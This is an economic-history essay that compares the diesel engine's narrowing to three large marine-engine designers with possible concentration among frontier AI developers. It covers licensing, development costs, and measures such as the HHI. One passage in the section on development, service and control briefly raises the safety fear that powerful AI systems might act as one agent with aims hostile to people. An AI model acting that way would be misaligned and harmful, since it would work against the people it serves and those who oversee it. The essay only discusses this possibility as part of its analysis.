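# From many producers to few: the diesel engine, other industries and frontier AI

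## The claim that technologies narrow, and how to measure it

In many industries, firms rush to make a new product, and years or decades later only a few producers remain. The others have failed, merged or moved on, often while sales are still growing. Agarwal (1998), in *Evolutionary trends of industry variables*, found that the number of American manufacturers rose and then fell for 25 of 33 products, including antibiotics and outboard motors. The diesel engine seems to fit this pattern. The German engineer Rudolf Diesel applied for a patent on it in 1892, many firms learned to build it over the following decades, and today very few design the largest kind, the slow-running engines that drive cargo ships. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, is a much younger technology with several competing producers, and the question is whether it is following the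 same pattern.

Here, a technology narrows when the number of organisations able to produce its best version falls and stays down. It does not narrow if two firms drop out in a bad year and two others replace them, or if fewer firms make old or simple versions but as many as before can make the best one. A technology can narrow while its use spreads to nearly everyone.

### The argument, step by step

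The argument from the diesel engine to AI has five premises:

1. Many technologies start with many producers and end with few.
2. The diesel engine did so.
3. Two things caused this: the capital needed to compete rose, and the easy improvements ran out.
4. The same two causes act on frontier AI.
5. Nothing offsets them.

If all five hold, frontier AI will narrow too.

Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a bust like those of the railroads could let the dominant AI firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The diesel comparison is a hypothesis to test, and it involves a different mechanism. Rising costs and a technology that gets harder to improve would be enough to reduce the number of producers, even without a crash.

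Many technologies narrow to a few producers, but some do not, so the pattern gives only a rough starting expectation for a new one. The diesel engine adds a single case, which is useful evidence about AI only if the same causes apply to both. If diesel producers dwindled mainly because of mergers, patents or state policy, high costs in AI would be a weak reason to expect the same result. The two proposed causes also work differently. A rising capital requirement shuts out organisations that cannot raise the money, however good their ideas. When easy gains run out, each further improvement takes more work, which favours large research staffs. But this also slows the leader, making it easier to catch, so the exhaustion of easy gains could in principle increase the number of producers.

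The cost premise already has defenders in the AI literature. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes new governing institutions, argues that if the cost of computing clusters and frontier models keeps rising to hundreds of billions of dollars, that trend alone will limit frontier training to a tiny number of organizations. The prediction depends heavily on that condition. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) also treats high development costs as a force for concentration, and adds the ties between chipmakers, cloud companies, model developers and the products through which people use the models. Yet it also lists factors that work against concentration: smaller models, falling costs of running a model, models that anyone can download, and computing capacity that newcomers can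 rent. Read literally, the premise that nothing offsets the two causes is therefore false. The argument needs a weaker premise, that nothing offsets them enough to prevent concentration, and whether that is true depends on how large the offsetting effects are.

### What making a frontier model involves

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. In pre-training, a computer sets these numbers by running the model over an enormous body of text, having it predict the next fragment, and adjusting the numbers slightly after each batch of predictions to reduce the errors. Over a very large number of adjustments, the model learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason. Developers then fine-tune the model by further adjusting the same numbers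 with smaller and more carefully chosen material, such as worked examples, people's ratings of answers, or tasks whose results a program can check.

These stages need different inputs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pre-training generally takes large amounts of computing and data, so policies on access to either affect this stage most. Preparing the data and some kinds of fine-tuning take a lot of human labour. Before training starts, teams have to collect the data, clean it, remove duplicates and filter out harmful content. Different developers sometimes carry out different stages, so a model can have more than one developer.

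Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the usual measure of a training run's size. The operations run on specialised chips in data centres. Economists call the money spent on a run a sunk cost, because a firm must spend it to compete and cannot recover it if nobody wants the model or the firm leaves the market. The finished model is a file that costs almost nothing to copy, although running each copy takes chips and electricity. In contrast, a firm that has the drawings for a ship engine still has to cast, machine and test each engine it makes.

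Some developers publish a model's weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run or fine-tune this open-weight model without asking permission. But they do not receive the computing capacity, staff or (usually) training data used to make it, so they may be unable to make the next model.

The standard for "frontier" also rises over time. A developer whose model led the field a year ago is no longer at the frontier if it has produced nothing better since, even though that model works as well as it did. Anyone counting frontier developers therefore has to state how far behind the best model a developer may be and still be included.

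### Four meanings of diffusion and openness

People who call a technology "widely diffused" or "open" may mean any of several things. Definitions in economics can also be broad. *Diffusion* (Bryan, 2024), a set of teaching slides for the National Bureau of Economic Research, defines diffusion as the change over time in who produces and uses an invention, and where. When asking whether a technology has narrowed, it is safer to separate four things: how many users it has, how many producers it has, how freely knowledge of it circulates, and how easily a newcomer can start producing it.

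In everyday terms, a technology widens when more people use it. But the number of users can grow without any growth in the number of producers, so even a billion users are not evidence against narrowing. Makrehchi (2025) argues in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that access to personal computing, the internet, mobile networks and now AI opened fastest for users, while production and research stayed concentrated because of economies of scale.

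Michael Gort and Steven Klepper's 1982 study of new products tracked the number of producers, and later research on the rise and fall of producer numbers takes that study as its starting point. Gort and Konakayama (1978), in *A Model of Diffusion in the Production of an Innovation*, used the same set of product histories. They defined "diffusion in production" as the "increase in number of producers, or net entry", and distinguished it from the more familiar spread of a new product among its users. They describe the stages that Gort and Klepper had found, from a lone producer through rapid entry to a decline in numbers, as stages of diffusion in this sense. So when researchers in this field report that diffusion stopped, sales may still have been rising.

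Knowledge can travel further than either. Bryan separates the spread of ideas from the adoption of goods, and adds that ideas "do not transmit for free" because somebody has to explain, learn and adapt them. Open-weight models show the gap between knowledge and production. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) cites a count by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Each derivative starts from weights that Alibaba trained, so the count is good evidence that people can adapt a published model, but not that they could train a rival to it.

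Ease of entry is the hardest of the four to observe, because a count of producers mixes entry with exit. Gort and Konakayama start from simple bookkeeping. Let *N* be the number of firms that could plausibly enter, *n* the number already producing, *p* the chance that an outsider enters in a given year and *q* the chance that a producer leaves. The expected yearly change in the number of producers is then

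*p*(*N* − *n*) − *qn*.

If the two chances stay fixed, the number of producers settles at *pN*/(*p* + *q*). With a hundred plausible firms, an entry chance of 10% and an exit chance of 5%, it settles at about 67. If the exit chance rises to 20%, the number falls to about 33 because producers fail quickly, although outsiders still arrive in numbers. It also falls to about 33 if the exit chance stays at 5% and the entry chance drops to 2.5%, because hardly anyone new can get in. A falling count cannot by itself show which of these has happened, and the premise about causes depends on knowing.

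In practice, the entry chance varies. Gort and Konakayama studied six products, including transistors, television receivers and the insecticide DDT, and found that a larger number of existing producers drew more firms in. They thought this was because existing producers showed that the business could be profitable. But the experience and goodwill those producers had built up kept newcomers out. Gort and Konakayama also expected fast technical change to reduce this second effect by making old experience less valuable, but their evidence for this was weaker. Their data stop at each product's peak number of firms, so they show how that number rises and bear only indirectly on how it falls.

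### Who develops, who serves, who controls

Matthew Barnett, in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, makes a related complaint about the word "concentrated". The writer Richard Ngo had proposed placing AI's rise to great power on a range from one organisation in one country to many organisations in many countries. Barnett found this too vague and distinguished three kinds of concentration. Development is concentrated if a few actors make most of the leading models. Service provision is concentrated if a few companies host the models and sell access to them. Control is concentrated if a few people decide what the AI systems do. These need not occur together, since a few developers could license their models to hundreds of hosts, and a few hosts could leave millions of users free to set their own tasks.

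Barnett reads the evidence as showing that development was becoming concentrated, services were probably consolidating, and control was still diffuse because users choose the tasks. The distinction between development and control matters for a well-known fear in AI safety, that all powerful AI systems might act as one agent with aims hostile to people. That outcome requires concentrated control, and Barnett argues that having few developers is not enough to cause it.

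A commenter objected that the three form a chain, in which whoever holds the models and the machines can cut everyone else off, and expected them to do so once AI became powerful enough. Barnett answered with the example of Amazon, which rents out servers. Amazon ultimately controls its machines, but it gives its customers wide discretion because it depends on their payments, and contracts can bind a host much as they bind a bank. Barnett also granted that people may misjudge who is in control, and that a government could nationalise AI.

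The reply successfully defends the three definitions. It does less to show that the three vary independently, because the restraint it describes lasts only while a developer gains more from customers' payments than from keeping the model to itself. The narrowing claim is only about development, but if the commenter is right, having few developers would eventually affect services and control too.

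### Counts, shares and the concentration index

The simplest measure of concentration is the number of producers, but it ignores their size. The combined share of the largest firms, often the top four, accounts for size but not for how those firms divide that share. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities use, covers every firm by adding up the squares of their percentage market shares. Ten firms with 10% each give an HHI of 10 × 10² = 1,000, four firms with 25% each give 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a single firm with the whole market gives 10,000.

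| Invented market | Producers | Share of top four | HHI | Number of equal firms with the same HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal firms | 10 | 40% | 1,000 | 10 |
| Four equal firms | 4 | 100% | 2,500 | 4 |
| One firm with 55%, nine with 5% each | 10 | 70% | 3,250 | about 3 |

The lopsided market in the last row has as many producers as the first. It is less concentrated than the market of four equal firms by top-four share, but the most concentrated of the three by HHI. The last column is 10,000 divided by the HHI, a measure that Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses to compare very different markets. United States agencies now call a market highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800, down from the earlier threshold of 2,500. A market of five equal firms has an HHI of 2,000, so it counts as highly concentrated now but would not have before.

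Published values also depend on how the analyst treats small firms that a source groups as "others". If "others" hold 30%, squaring that share as though it belonged to one firm adds 900 points. Akimitsu adds nothing for them, so those figures are minimums.

A deeper limitation of the index is that it measures market shares, while narrowing is about the ability to produce. A firm with 2% of sales may still be able to build the best product, and the index can rise simply because buyers move to one supplier while its rivals remain as capable as before. A count of able organisations, with the cut-off stated, comes closest to the definition. The lag between a capability's first appearance and another producer matching it is also useful, with shares as supporting evidence.

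### Where the market ends

Each of these measures needs a boundary, and moving the boundary can reverse the result. Akimitsu cites a study of the wider American economy in which Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues found that product-market concentration rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally. A chain that opens a branch in every town can cause both changes, because its national share grows while each town gains another shop.

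For AI, too, the score depends on what one counts. In Akimitsu's figures, frontier models score near 500 when grouped by developer and above 5,000 when grouped by country, because nearly all the developers are American or Chinese. One step back in the supply chain, the machines that print the most advanced chips all come from ASML of the Netherlands, so they score 10,000. The score by developer is low partly because the sample defines the frontier broadly. It includes 164 "frontier" models for 2025 alone, most of which cannot have been close to that year's best. A count that broad could stay level even if the group at the very top shrank to two.

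The market for downloadable open models has become less concentrated. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) traces how Google, Meta and OpenAI lost their early dominance, while the share of downloads going to developers outside the top twenty rose from about 20% to more than half. Many of the newcomers were individuals and small groups building on models that others had released, so the finding is more about adaptation and use than about who can train a model from scratch.

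The number of diesel-engine producers depends on whether we count every company that builds the engines or only those that design them. Everllence, the ship-engine company that was formerly MAN, designs engines and licenses other companies to build them. Its paper *Two-stroke marine engine in production* describes how these licensees, once largely European, are now mostly Asian. Counting only designers would exclude the licensees and leave Everllence and the few other companies that design such engines themselves. This count fits the definition of narrowing better, because a licensee can build the best engine only while a designer supplies the drawings, unless it has since learned to design one itself.

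## How diesel engine building opened to many firms, 1892 to 1939

A diesel engine burns oil inside a cylinder and lights it without a spark. Air heats up when a piston compresses it, and if the piston compresses it far enough, oil sprayed into the hot air catches fire. Megson and Jones (1916), in *The Diesel Engine in Practice*, describe the four strokes of the usual early engine:

1. The piston moves down and draws plain air into the cylinder.
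2. The valves close and the piston moves up. It compresses the air to about 500 pounds per square inch, some 34 times atmospheric pressure, which heats the air to about 1,000°F (540°C).
3. As the piston starts down again, a valve sprays in oil. The oil burns on contact with the hot air, and the expanding gas drives the piston down.
4. The piston moves up and pushes out the burnt gas.

Diesel's engine compresses the air alone and adds the fuel at the end of compression. It can therefore use higher pressures than an engine that compresses fuel and air together, in which the mixture would ignite too early. The higher pressure lets it turn more of the fuel's heat into work.

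A two-stroke engine fits the same sequence into one upward and one downward stroke. While the piston is near the bottom, a pump blows in fresh air, which drives out the burnt gas. Each cylinder then produces power twice as often, but it is harder to cool. Large, slow ship engines were eventually built this way.

### From patent to working engine

Diesel's German patent dates from February 1892. Griffiths (1994) recounts in *Development and Decline of the British Crosshead Type Marine Propulsion Diesel Engine* that other inventors had come close. Akroyd Stuart had patented an oil engine in 1890 that lit its fuel with a hot, uncooled part of the combustion chamber. Emil Capitaine asked the Berlin patent office to annul Diesel's patent, arguing that he had built an engine on the same principle in the 1880s. The office refused in April 1897.

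The patent described a process that nobody had yet got to work at a useful scale. Diesel first considered pressures as high as 250 bar, about 250 times atmospheric pressure, and took out another patent when this proved impractical. In 1893 three large companies began work on his engine: Maschinenfabrik Augsburg, a German machine works that later became MAN; Krupp, the German steelmaker; and Sulzer, a Swiss engineering firm. Krupp offered Diesel a salary of 30,000 marks a year, according to Brunt's *Rudolf Diesel Cast of Characters*. The first tests at Augsburg that year ended in an explosion. A revised engine ran for one minute in February 1894, according to the encyclopaedia article *Diesel, Rudolf*, and Diesel spent most of the next three years improving it.

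On 17 February 1897 Moritz Schröter, a professor in Munich, carried out the official test of Diesel's engine. The engine weighed 4.5 tonnes and produced 18 horsepower. It turned 35% of the fuel's heat into work on the piston, and 75% of that work reached the shaft, so its net efficiency was about 26%, as IEEE Spectrum's *The Diesel Engine at 120* reports. Steam engines of the time were usually no more than 10% efficient, so they needed at least two and a half times as much heat to do the same work.

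Diesel believed he now had a product ready to sell. But the engine needed another eleven years of improvement, according to the University of Houston's *Rudolf Diesel*, which draws on the work of the historian Lynwood Bryant. Other engineers made most of the improvements, and Diesel irritated them by treating their work as minor.

### What the licensees bought

Diesel sold the rights country by country, often before the engine was reliable. Griffiths lists the early buyers, beginning with Carels of Ghent and Dyckhoff of Bar-le-Duc in France in 1894. Mirrlees, Watson & Yaryan of Glasgow followed in March 1897 and the American brewer Adolphus Busch in October. The Danish shipbuilder Burmeister & Wain (B&W), the Swedish financier Marcus Wallenberg and the Nobel engine works in St Petersburg took licences early in 1898.

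Some of them paid very large sums. Busch paid a million marks for exclusive American rights, according to the study guide SuperSummary, or 33 times the annual salary Krupp had offered Diesel. Åsbrink (2011) gives the price of the Russian rights as 800,000 marks, with 600,000 in cash and 200,000 for shares in a new company, though another article by Åsbrink puts it at a million. The Glasgow licence was probably much cheaper, as SuperSummary describes an agreement from the same month for 100,000 marks plus 25% of sales.

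A blank contract for firms in Germany, translated into English as Missouri Over There's *Contract of the Firms*, shows the terms for an ordinary licensee. The owners of the patent rights had to supply complete working drawings for certain sizes of engine and share all their experience of building them. In return, the licensee paid a non-refundable fee and a royalty of 20% of the selling price on engines of up to 16 horsepower, or 30% on larger ones. It owed a minimum amount each year even if it sold nothing, and it could not sell engines below the owners' minimum price.

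The contract also required each licensee to share its improvements with the others free of charge, even if it had patented them. No firm could hire another's diesel engineers or workmen within two years of their leaving, unless the old employer agreed in writing. Knowledge could therefore move quickly between licensees, while outsiders found it hard to get. However, firms could keep to themselves any devices that adapted the engine to special uses, such as ships and locomotives. An ordinary ship's engine has to run backwards as well as forwards, so each firm was left to solve the valuable problem of reversing the engine on its own. Sulzer introduced the first directly reversible marine engine in 1905.

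Having Diesel's drawings did not guarantee that a firm could build a working engine. The Nobel works started building a 20-horsepower engine from them but stopped when some details proved unsuitable. Its engineer Anton Carlsund and his staff then completely redesigned the engine, and their version worked very well. B&W signed its contract in January 1898 but delivered its first engine only in 1904, according to MarineLink's *MAN B&W Celebrates 100th Anniversary Of Diesel Engine License Agreement*. Griffiths counts 31 companies with licences by 1901, which is a good measure of interest in the engine but overstates how many firms could build a dependable one.

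### After the patents expired

Griffiths dates the end of Diesel's patent protection to 1907, while Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Diesel engine design and manufacture* gives 1910. Protection also ended at different times in different countries. Once it ended, a firm could build diesel engines without paying Diesel's companies and sell them anywhere. Territorial rights had previously restricted sales. In 1903 B&W had to turn down a Russian request for a diesel ship because it did not own the Russian rights, and around 1910 it approached Russian manufacturers again.

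The change was clearest in the United States, where Busch had held the only licence. Megson and Jones wrote in 1916 that the country had had very few builders until four years earlier and now had twenty or more. The timing fits the expiry of Diesel's American patents, which lasted 17 years and which he had taken out somewhat later than his European ones. Interest in the engine was rising anyway, so the patents do not explain all of the increase.

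Once the patents expired, firms could legally build diesel engines, but they still needed the practical knowledge to do it. Megson and Jones thought the patents were of little use to anyone building an engine, because they described what the engine should do at a time when hardly anyone had made one. The useful knowledge was in the drawings and the engineers' experience, and neither became public when the patents lapsed. Several of the new American builders adopted foreign designs. In April 1911, Busch's company agreed with Sulzer to exchange patents and rights and to divide territories (Missouri Over There, *Busch-Sulzer Agreement*, 1911).

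Firms therefore went on buying licences, now from whoever had the best design. When Hawthorn Leslie, a shipbuilder on the Tyne, took a licence from the Dutch firm Werkspoor in 1920, it paid 21,000 guilders (about £2,400) and received a complete set of working drawings and the right to send three engineers to the Dutch factory for training. It owed the same amount again when it fitted its first ship, and a third time when its orders reached 3,000 horsepower. By 1924 four continental designers (Sulzer, B&W, MAN and Werkspoor) had 68 licences in force between them. There were far more builders than before, but many depended on a few design offices.

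### Whom the field was open to

Diesel wanted his engine to help small workshops. The steam engine was big, expensive and wasteful, so it favoured large factories. He hoped a small engine that ran on local fuel would let watchmakers, cobblers and dentists compete. "It is undoubtedly better to decentralize small industry as much as possible," he wrote, in a passage that the blogger mortimus reproduces. Instead, as IEEE Spectrum points out, diesels came to power the cargo ships, freight trains and lorries that made centralised mass production possible.

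Diesel was much less democratic about who should build the engine than about who should use it. In the introduction to a 1912 engineering book, he wrote that few factories were good enough to make his engine and that lesser firms should not try. The University of Houston calls this arrogant. The claim was also self-serving, since it flattered the licensees, but the record mostly supports it.

The 1897 engine weighed a quarter of a tonne for each horsepower, and its parts had to withstand pressures that most workshops had never dealt with. Even experienced firms struggled. Richardsons Westgarth, an established builder of ships' engines in north-east England, worked under licence from Carels on the engine for *Eavestone*, a British cargo ship of 1912. Carels supervised the construction and made the cylinders, pistons and covers in Ghent. The ship still spent January to July 1913 in the Azores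 waiting for repairs, which included a full set of new pistons and cylinder covers.

Nearly all the early licensees were machine works, steelmakers or shipbuilders. Busch and Wallenberg came from outside engineering, but they had enough money to set up companies that employed engineers. A lone inventor could still contribute an idea. H. F. Fullagar patented an unusual engine in 1909, and an established engineering firm built the first large one for him. Later inventors were less successful. W. D. McLaren presented a new design in 1924, but it seems never to have been built. O. E. Jorgensen, a former B&W manager, persuaded a shipyard in Hull to build his engine and test it in 1930, but nobody bought one.

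Heavy engineering firms could therefore enter the field, but few tinkerers could. Most of the firms that might have entered did not. In 1925 only 20 of roughly 90 British shipbuilding firms built large marine diesels or held a licence to do so. In Gort and Konakayama's model, the number of producers depends partly on how many firms could plausibly enter. For the diesel engine, that number was in the dozens or hundreds, not thousands.

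### The British designs

Britain developed more designs for large marine diesels than any other country. These were crosshead engines, in which a sliding block between the piston and the connecting rod takes the sideways force and allows a long, slow stroke. Most reached the market just after the First World War. British firms had spent the war on military work, while Sulzer, B&W and Werkspoor, all in neutral countries, kept improving their engines.

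Buying a licence would have been quicker, but British engineers disagreed about whether to do so. *The Engineer*, a journal, argued in 1913 that a firm learns more from overcoming its own failures than from adopting someone else's solution. W. F. Rabbidge, a designer at the arms and shipbuilding company Vickers, later took the other side, arguing that engineers should put their company's shareholders and customers before their own pride as designers.

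Griffiths, in *British Marine Industry and the Diesel Engine*, traces what happened to each design, ship by ship.

| Engine and builder | First ship | Ships fitted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickers | 1916 | 11 or 12 | Broken crankshafts; too little power for bigger ships; Vickers took a MAN licence |
| Neptune (Swan Hunter) | 1922 | 11 | Showed promise, but Swan Hunter did not license it; owners replaced the engines in four ships |
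| North British, four-stroke | 1921 | 6 | Expensive, and out of date when it appeared |
| North British, sliding-cylinder | 1924 | 3 | Failed badly; owners had replaced all three by 1928 |
| Fullagar (Cammell Laird) | 1920 | 9 | Persistent faults; owners replaced the engines in seven ships |
| Scott-Still, then plain Scott | 1924 | 2, then 3 | Efficient but too complicated; Scott turned to warships |
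| Richardsons Westgarth | 1929 | 3 by 1939, 2 later | Technically advanced, but few owners would risk it |
| Doxford | 1921 (engine ready in 1919) | 5 engines of the first type by 1924, many more later | Commercial success, with ten licences granted by 1939 |

Several of these engines had bold designs. The Scott-Still engine used waste heat to raise steam, which also pushed on the pistons. This saved fuel, but by the mid-1920s ordinary diesels had become so efficient that the saving no longer justified the extra machinery. The North British sliding-cylinder engine burned fuel at both ends of the cylinder to get more power from less space. Its designer made the cylinder itself move so that no piston rod had to pass through the hot gas. This added friction and many seals, and the engines failed even during trials.

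Doxford, a shipbuilder in Sunderland, put two pistons in each cylinder, and the burning fuel drove them apart. This design needed no cylinder cover, one of the parts that had given trouble in the firm's earlier test engine.

### What Doxford had to sell

By 1919 Doxford had spent £100,000 developing its engine. It charged each licensee £10,000 at the start and then £1 for every horsepower the licensee built. The first commercial engine produced 3,000 horsepower, so a licensee would pay Doxford £3,000 for each engine of that size it built.

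What Doxford earned on an engine it built itself depended on its profit margin. In 1928 a Doxford engine with steam-driven auxiliary machinery cost about £24.8 per horsepower, or £74,400 for 3,000 horsepower. If 10% of this was profit, each engine contributed £7,440 towards the £100,000. The number of its own engines that Doxford had to sell was then

*n* = (100,000 − 10,000*L*) / (*m* + 3,000*k*),

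where *L* is the number of licences sold, *m* is the profit in pounds on each Doxford-built engine, and *k* is the number of engines that licensees build for each one that Doxford builds. Doxford had six licensees by the end of the 1920s. The table rounds up to whole engines and shows three assumed profit margins.

| Profit margin | No licensees | Six licensees who pay the fee but build nothing | Six licensees who together build as many engines as Doxford |
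|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27 | 11 | 6 |
| 10% | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| 20% | 7 | 3 | 3 |

Doxford and its customers took up only five engines of the first type between 1919 and 1924. At a 10% margin, those engines would have covered a little over a third of the original £100,000 outlay, and six licence fees would have covered another 60%. Four more British firms took licences in the 1930s. If all ten licensees paid the full fee, the fees alone would have covered the outlay.

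These figures leave out interest and the cost of later improvements, so the actual break-even points were higher. At 5% interest, the unpaid £100,000 would have cost £5,000 a year, more than the royalty on one large engine. A smaller 1,250-horsepower engine, the size Vickers put in most of its tankers, would have contributed only £3,100 on the same assumptions, so a firm would have had to sell 33 of them to recover £100,000.

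The initial licence fees mattered most in the early years because few licensees built many engines. In the 1920s the only really active one was Sun Shipbuilding in Pennsylvania. By the end of the 1930s, licensees had built more Doxford engines than Doxford itself had. The licence income let Doxford correct faults and design new versions, including one for passenger ships that vibrated less.

Even so, Doxford granted licences to firms that asked but did not seek out licensees. Vickers considered a licence in 1924 and found the terms too expensive. For the first 3,000 horsepower, a Doxford licensee paid £13,000, while Hawthorn Leslie's three payments to Werkspoor came to about £7,200. Sulzer, which sold its design more actively, already had 30 licensees in 1924.

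### Why most of the designs failed

Technical faults are probably enough to explain why the sliding-cylinder engine did not succeed. Vickers engines also had serious faults: they broke three crankshafts by 1930, and on four other occasions ships had to be towed to port. But Griffiths went through the weekly casualty reports of Lloyd's, the London shipping and insurance market, and concluded that British engines as a group were generally no worse than other diesels of the period. Successful designs also had faults, but their makers had enough income to fix them.

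Most British makers did not. The firms in the table other than Doxford put their engines into about fifty ships, or roughly eight per firm. Fifty engines of a single design, at Doxford's size and price, would have repaid its development more than three times over at a 10% margin. Because the orders were divided among so many firms, each had little money for the next version. Swan Hunter also controlled North British, so it paid for rival designs during a slump. Engines were costly to develop and a single yard received few orders, so Griffiths judged that "only licensing could repay the expenditure involved". Cammell Laird tried to find licensees for the Fullagar engine, but it paid its American agent only by commission, and he left when he was offered a full-time job.

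Shipowners wanted engines that other owners had already used for years, because a ship with a broken engine earns nothing. An engineer at Hawthorn Leslie reported in 1934 that customers nearly always asked for a make with a record at sea. A new engine could build up such a record only if somebody bought it first. Richardsons Westgarth tested its engine thoroughly in 1926 and 1927, persuaded one owner to try it in 1929, and then waited until 1934 for the next order. It had to accept a very strict contract to get that order, because the owner still regarded the engine as experimental.

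The British market was also unusually small for a country that built so many ships. The coal industry campaigned against engines that burned imported oil, and many shipowners stayed with steam. In 1937 the larger British tramp companies, whose ships went wherever there was cargo, owned 715 steamers and only 77 motor ships. High British prices were another difficulty. In 1925 the shipping company Furness Withy ordered five motor ships in Germany for £150,000 each, at least £60,000 less than any British yard had asked.

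Griffiths thinks British engine building would very likely have prospered if British owners had ordered more motor ships in the 1920s. That is plausible for the industry as a whole, but less so for every design in the table. More orders would have supported perhaps two or three of them, and owners would still have favoured whichever engine had the longest record. Several of these firms brought a design to market despite the £100,000 needed to develop an engine, but they could not sell enough engines to keep improving it.

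According to Griffiths, Doxford's was the only British design left when war broke out in 1939. Other British yards still built large marine diesels, mostly from drawings licensed from Doxford or designers on the continent.

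## How large marine diesel design narrowed to three firms

The largest diesels are slow two-stroke engines that turn a ship's propeller directly, at no more than about two revolutions a second. Dragsted's *The First 50 Years of Turbocharged 2-Stroke, Crosshead, Marine Diesel Engines* counts nine firms that designed them in 1952. Burmeister & Wain (B&W), MAN and Sulzer led the market. The others were Doxford in Britain, Stork and Werkspoor in the Netherlands, Götaverken in Sweden, Fiat in Italy and Mitsubishi in Japan. The number of firms later fell to three and has stayed there.

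| Date | Firm | What happened | Stated reason | Designers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Werkspoor | Merged with Stork, whose design formed the basis of new engines | None given | 8 |
| 1969 | Stork-Werkspoor | Stopped developing slow engines | Too small to pay for development; better prospects in faster engines | 7 |
| 1971–72 | Götaverken | Took a B&W licence and ended its own design | About 3% of the market, too little to pay for development | 6 |
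| 1980 | Doxford | State-owned British Shipbuilders stopped production | Poor sales while British shipbuilding shrank | 5 |
| 1980 | MAN and B&W | MAN bought B&W's engine business and dropped its own two-stroke design | B&W's majority owner was close to bankruptcy | 4 |
| Mid-1980s or later | Fiat, by then GMT | Took a Sulzer licence and ended its own design | None given | 3 |

The last date is uncertain because Dragsted puts the licence in the mid-1980s but says it came from New Sulzer Diesel, which began only in November 1990.

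Firms began leaving while the market was growing, as in other shakeouts. Demand for sea transport rose by about 10% a year after the war, and ships were getting bigger.

### Turbocharging

A turbocharger uses an engine's exhaust gas to spin a turbine, which drives a compressor that forces extra air into the cylinders. With more air, each cylinder can burn more oil and do more work. Many four-stroke engines had turbochargers by the mid-1930s. A two-stroke engine is harder to turbocharge because fresh air has to replace the burnt gas in the short time the piston spends near the bottom of the cylinder. At low power, the exhaust may also be too weak for the turbocharger to supply enough air.

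The nine firms moved air through the cylinder in different ways, and the difference had serious consequences in the 1970s. B&W and five others used uniflow scavenging, in which air enters near the bottom and burnt gas leaves at the top. MAN, Sulzer and Fiat let air in and burnt gas out through openings near the bottom, so the air had to travel up the cylinder and back down. Their engines, known as loop-scavenged or cross-scavenged, needed no exhaust valves and were cheaper to build.

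B&W was the first to send a turbocharged engine of this type to sea, in the tanker *Dorthe Mærsk* in October 1952. Turbocharging raised the power of each cylinder from 920 to 1,250 horsepower, reduced fuel use slightly and needed few modifications. Dragsted writes that B&W earned a fortune from it but put much of the money into its shipyard instead of its engine works.

Most rivals took more than two years to respond. Mitsubishi built a small experimental engine, then a full-size three-cylinder one, and developed its own turbocharger. Doxford also built a three-cylinder test engine. MAN tried nearly every arrangement of turbochargers and pumps, and later tested 64 layouts of the cylinder openings before it lengthened the stroke of one engine. Most of the others could draw on the experience of Brown Boveri (BBC), a Swiss company that supplied turbochargers to several of them. B&W found other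 suppliers, partly to stop its knowledge reaching competitors through BBC.

All nine firms eventually put a turbocharged engine to sea. Turbocharging required years of testing, but there is no sign that it forced any of them out.

### Larger cylinders and the first departures

Diesel makers also competed with steam turbines, which drove most of the biggest ships. Among ships of 23,000 tons deadweight or more, the diesel's share rose from about 20% in 1954 to 60% in 1960. Designers made their cylinders wider to win the rest.

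A wider cylinder is harder to cool because the greater force on its parts requires thicker walls, and a thicker wall gets hotter on the side facing the burning fuel. At first most designers scaled up their existing parts, which Dragsted says led to burned pistons, burned valves and cracked cylinders. Norwegian shipping interests became so dissatisfied that they organised a project to measure temperatures in engines at sea, and several designers joined mainly to avoid embarrassment.

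Between 1960 and 1965, all eight remaining designers put into service engines with cylinders 760 to 900 millimetres wide. Only four went on to cylinders about a metre wide: B&W in 1968, MAN and Sulzer in 1969, and Fiat in 1971. Each of these cylinders produced about 4,000 horsepower, roughly three times as much as a cylinder in B&W's first turbocharged engine. The cylinder covers on B&W's 1968 engine cracked so often that the company flew welders around the world to repair them.

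Large marine diesels are too big for long endurance tests on land. Designers therefore tried new parts in ships already at sea, and many shipowners in effect did the testing. A designer needed many engines in service to find the faults, and enough income to fix them. Doxford went further to test its new J-type. According to Riviera, it ran a nine-cylinder prototype ashore for over a year, then installed it in the *North Sands*, a 69,000-ton tanker that it had built and owned.

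In 1966 Stork-Werkspoor tried a cheaper approach, widening the cylinders of an existing engine to 900 millimetres without moving them further apart. This gave it the most powerful cylinder on the market. Three years later it gave up slow engines because it could not afford to keep up with the leaders, and moved to medium-speed engines, which run several times faster and usually drive the propeller through gears.

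Götaverken went from licensee to designer and back to licensee. It had built B&W engines under licence since 1915, and in 1937 it asked B&W to design a simpler one because customers complained about how much maintenance the existing engines needed. B&W refused, so Götaverken designed its own. Götaverken and its licensees built 539 turbocharged engines in all, only a quarter of them made by the licensees. "No engine development can be paid by so few produced engines," Dragsted concludes. Götaverken had also spent money on a medium-speed engine that never reached the market. When it returned to B&W for a licence in 1971, B&W took over its designers and test facilities for a time, and the Swedish team designed one of the engines in B&W's next range.

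Building a very large engine did not guarantee that a firm would survive as a designer. Fiat built one and later stopped designing engines. Mitsubishi built none of its own design, but it held licences from both Sulzer and B&W and could build their engines when its own were too small.

### The fuel-consumption race

The oil crisis of 1973–74 made fuel much more expensive and brought down the market for new tankers. B&W abandoned a design for a very powerful tanker engine, and designers began to put fuel economy ahead of power.

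A large propeller wastes less energy when it turns slowly. An engine can turn more slowly without losing power if its pistons travel further on each stroke, because each stroke then does more work. B&W had a long-stroke engine ready for testing in 1976, made mostly from existing parts. It turned 18% more slowly than the version it was based on, and B&W said this would save 5% of the fuel. Dragsted thinks 3% to 5% was more realistic, plus a small saving inside the engine.

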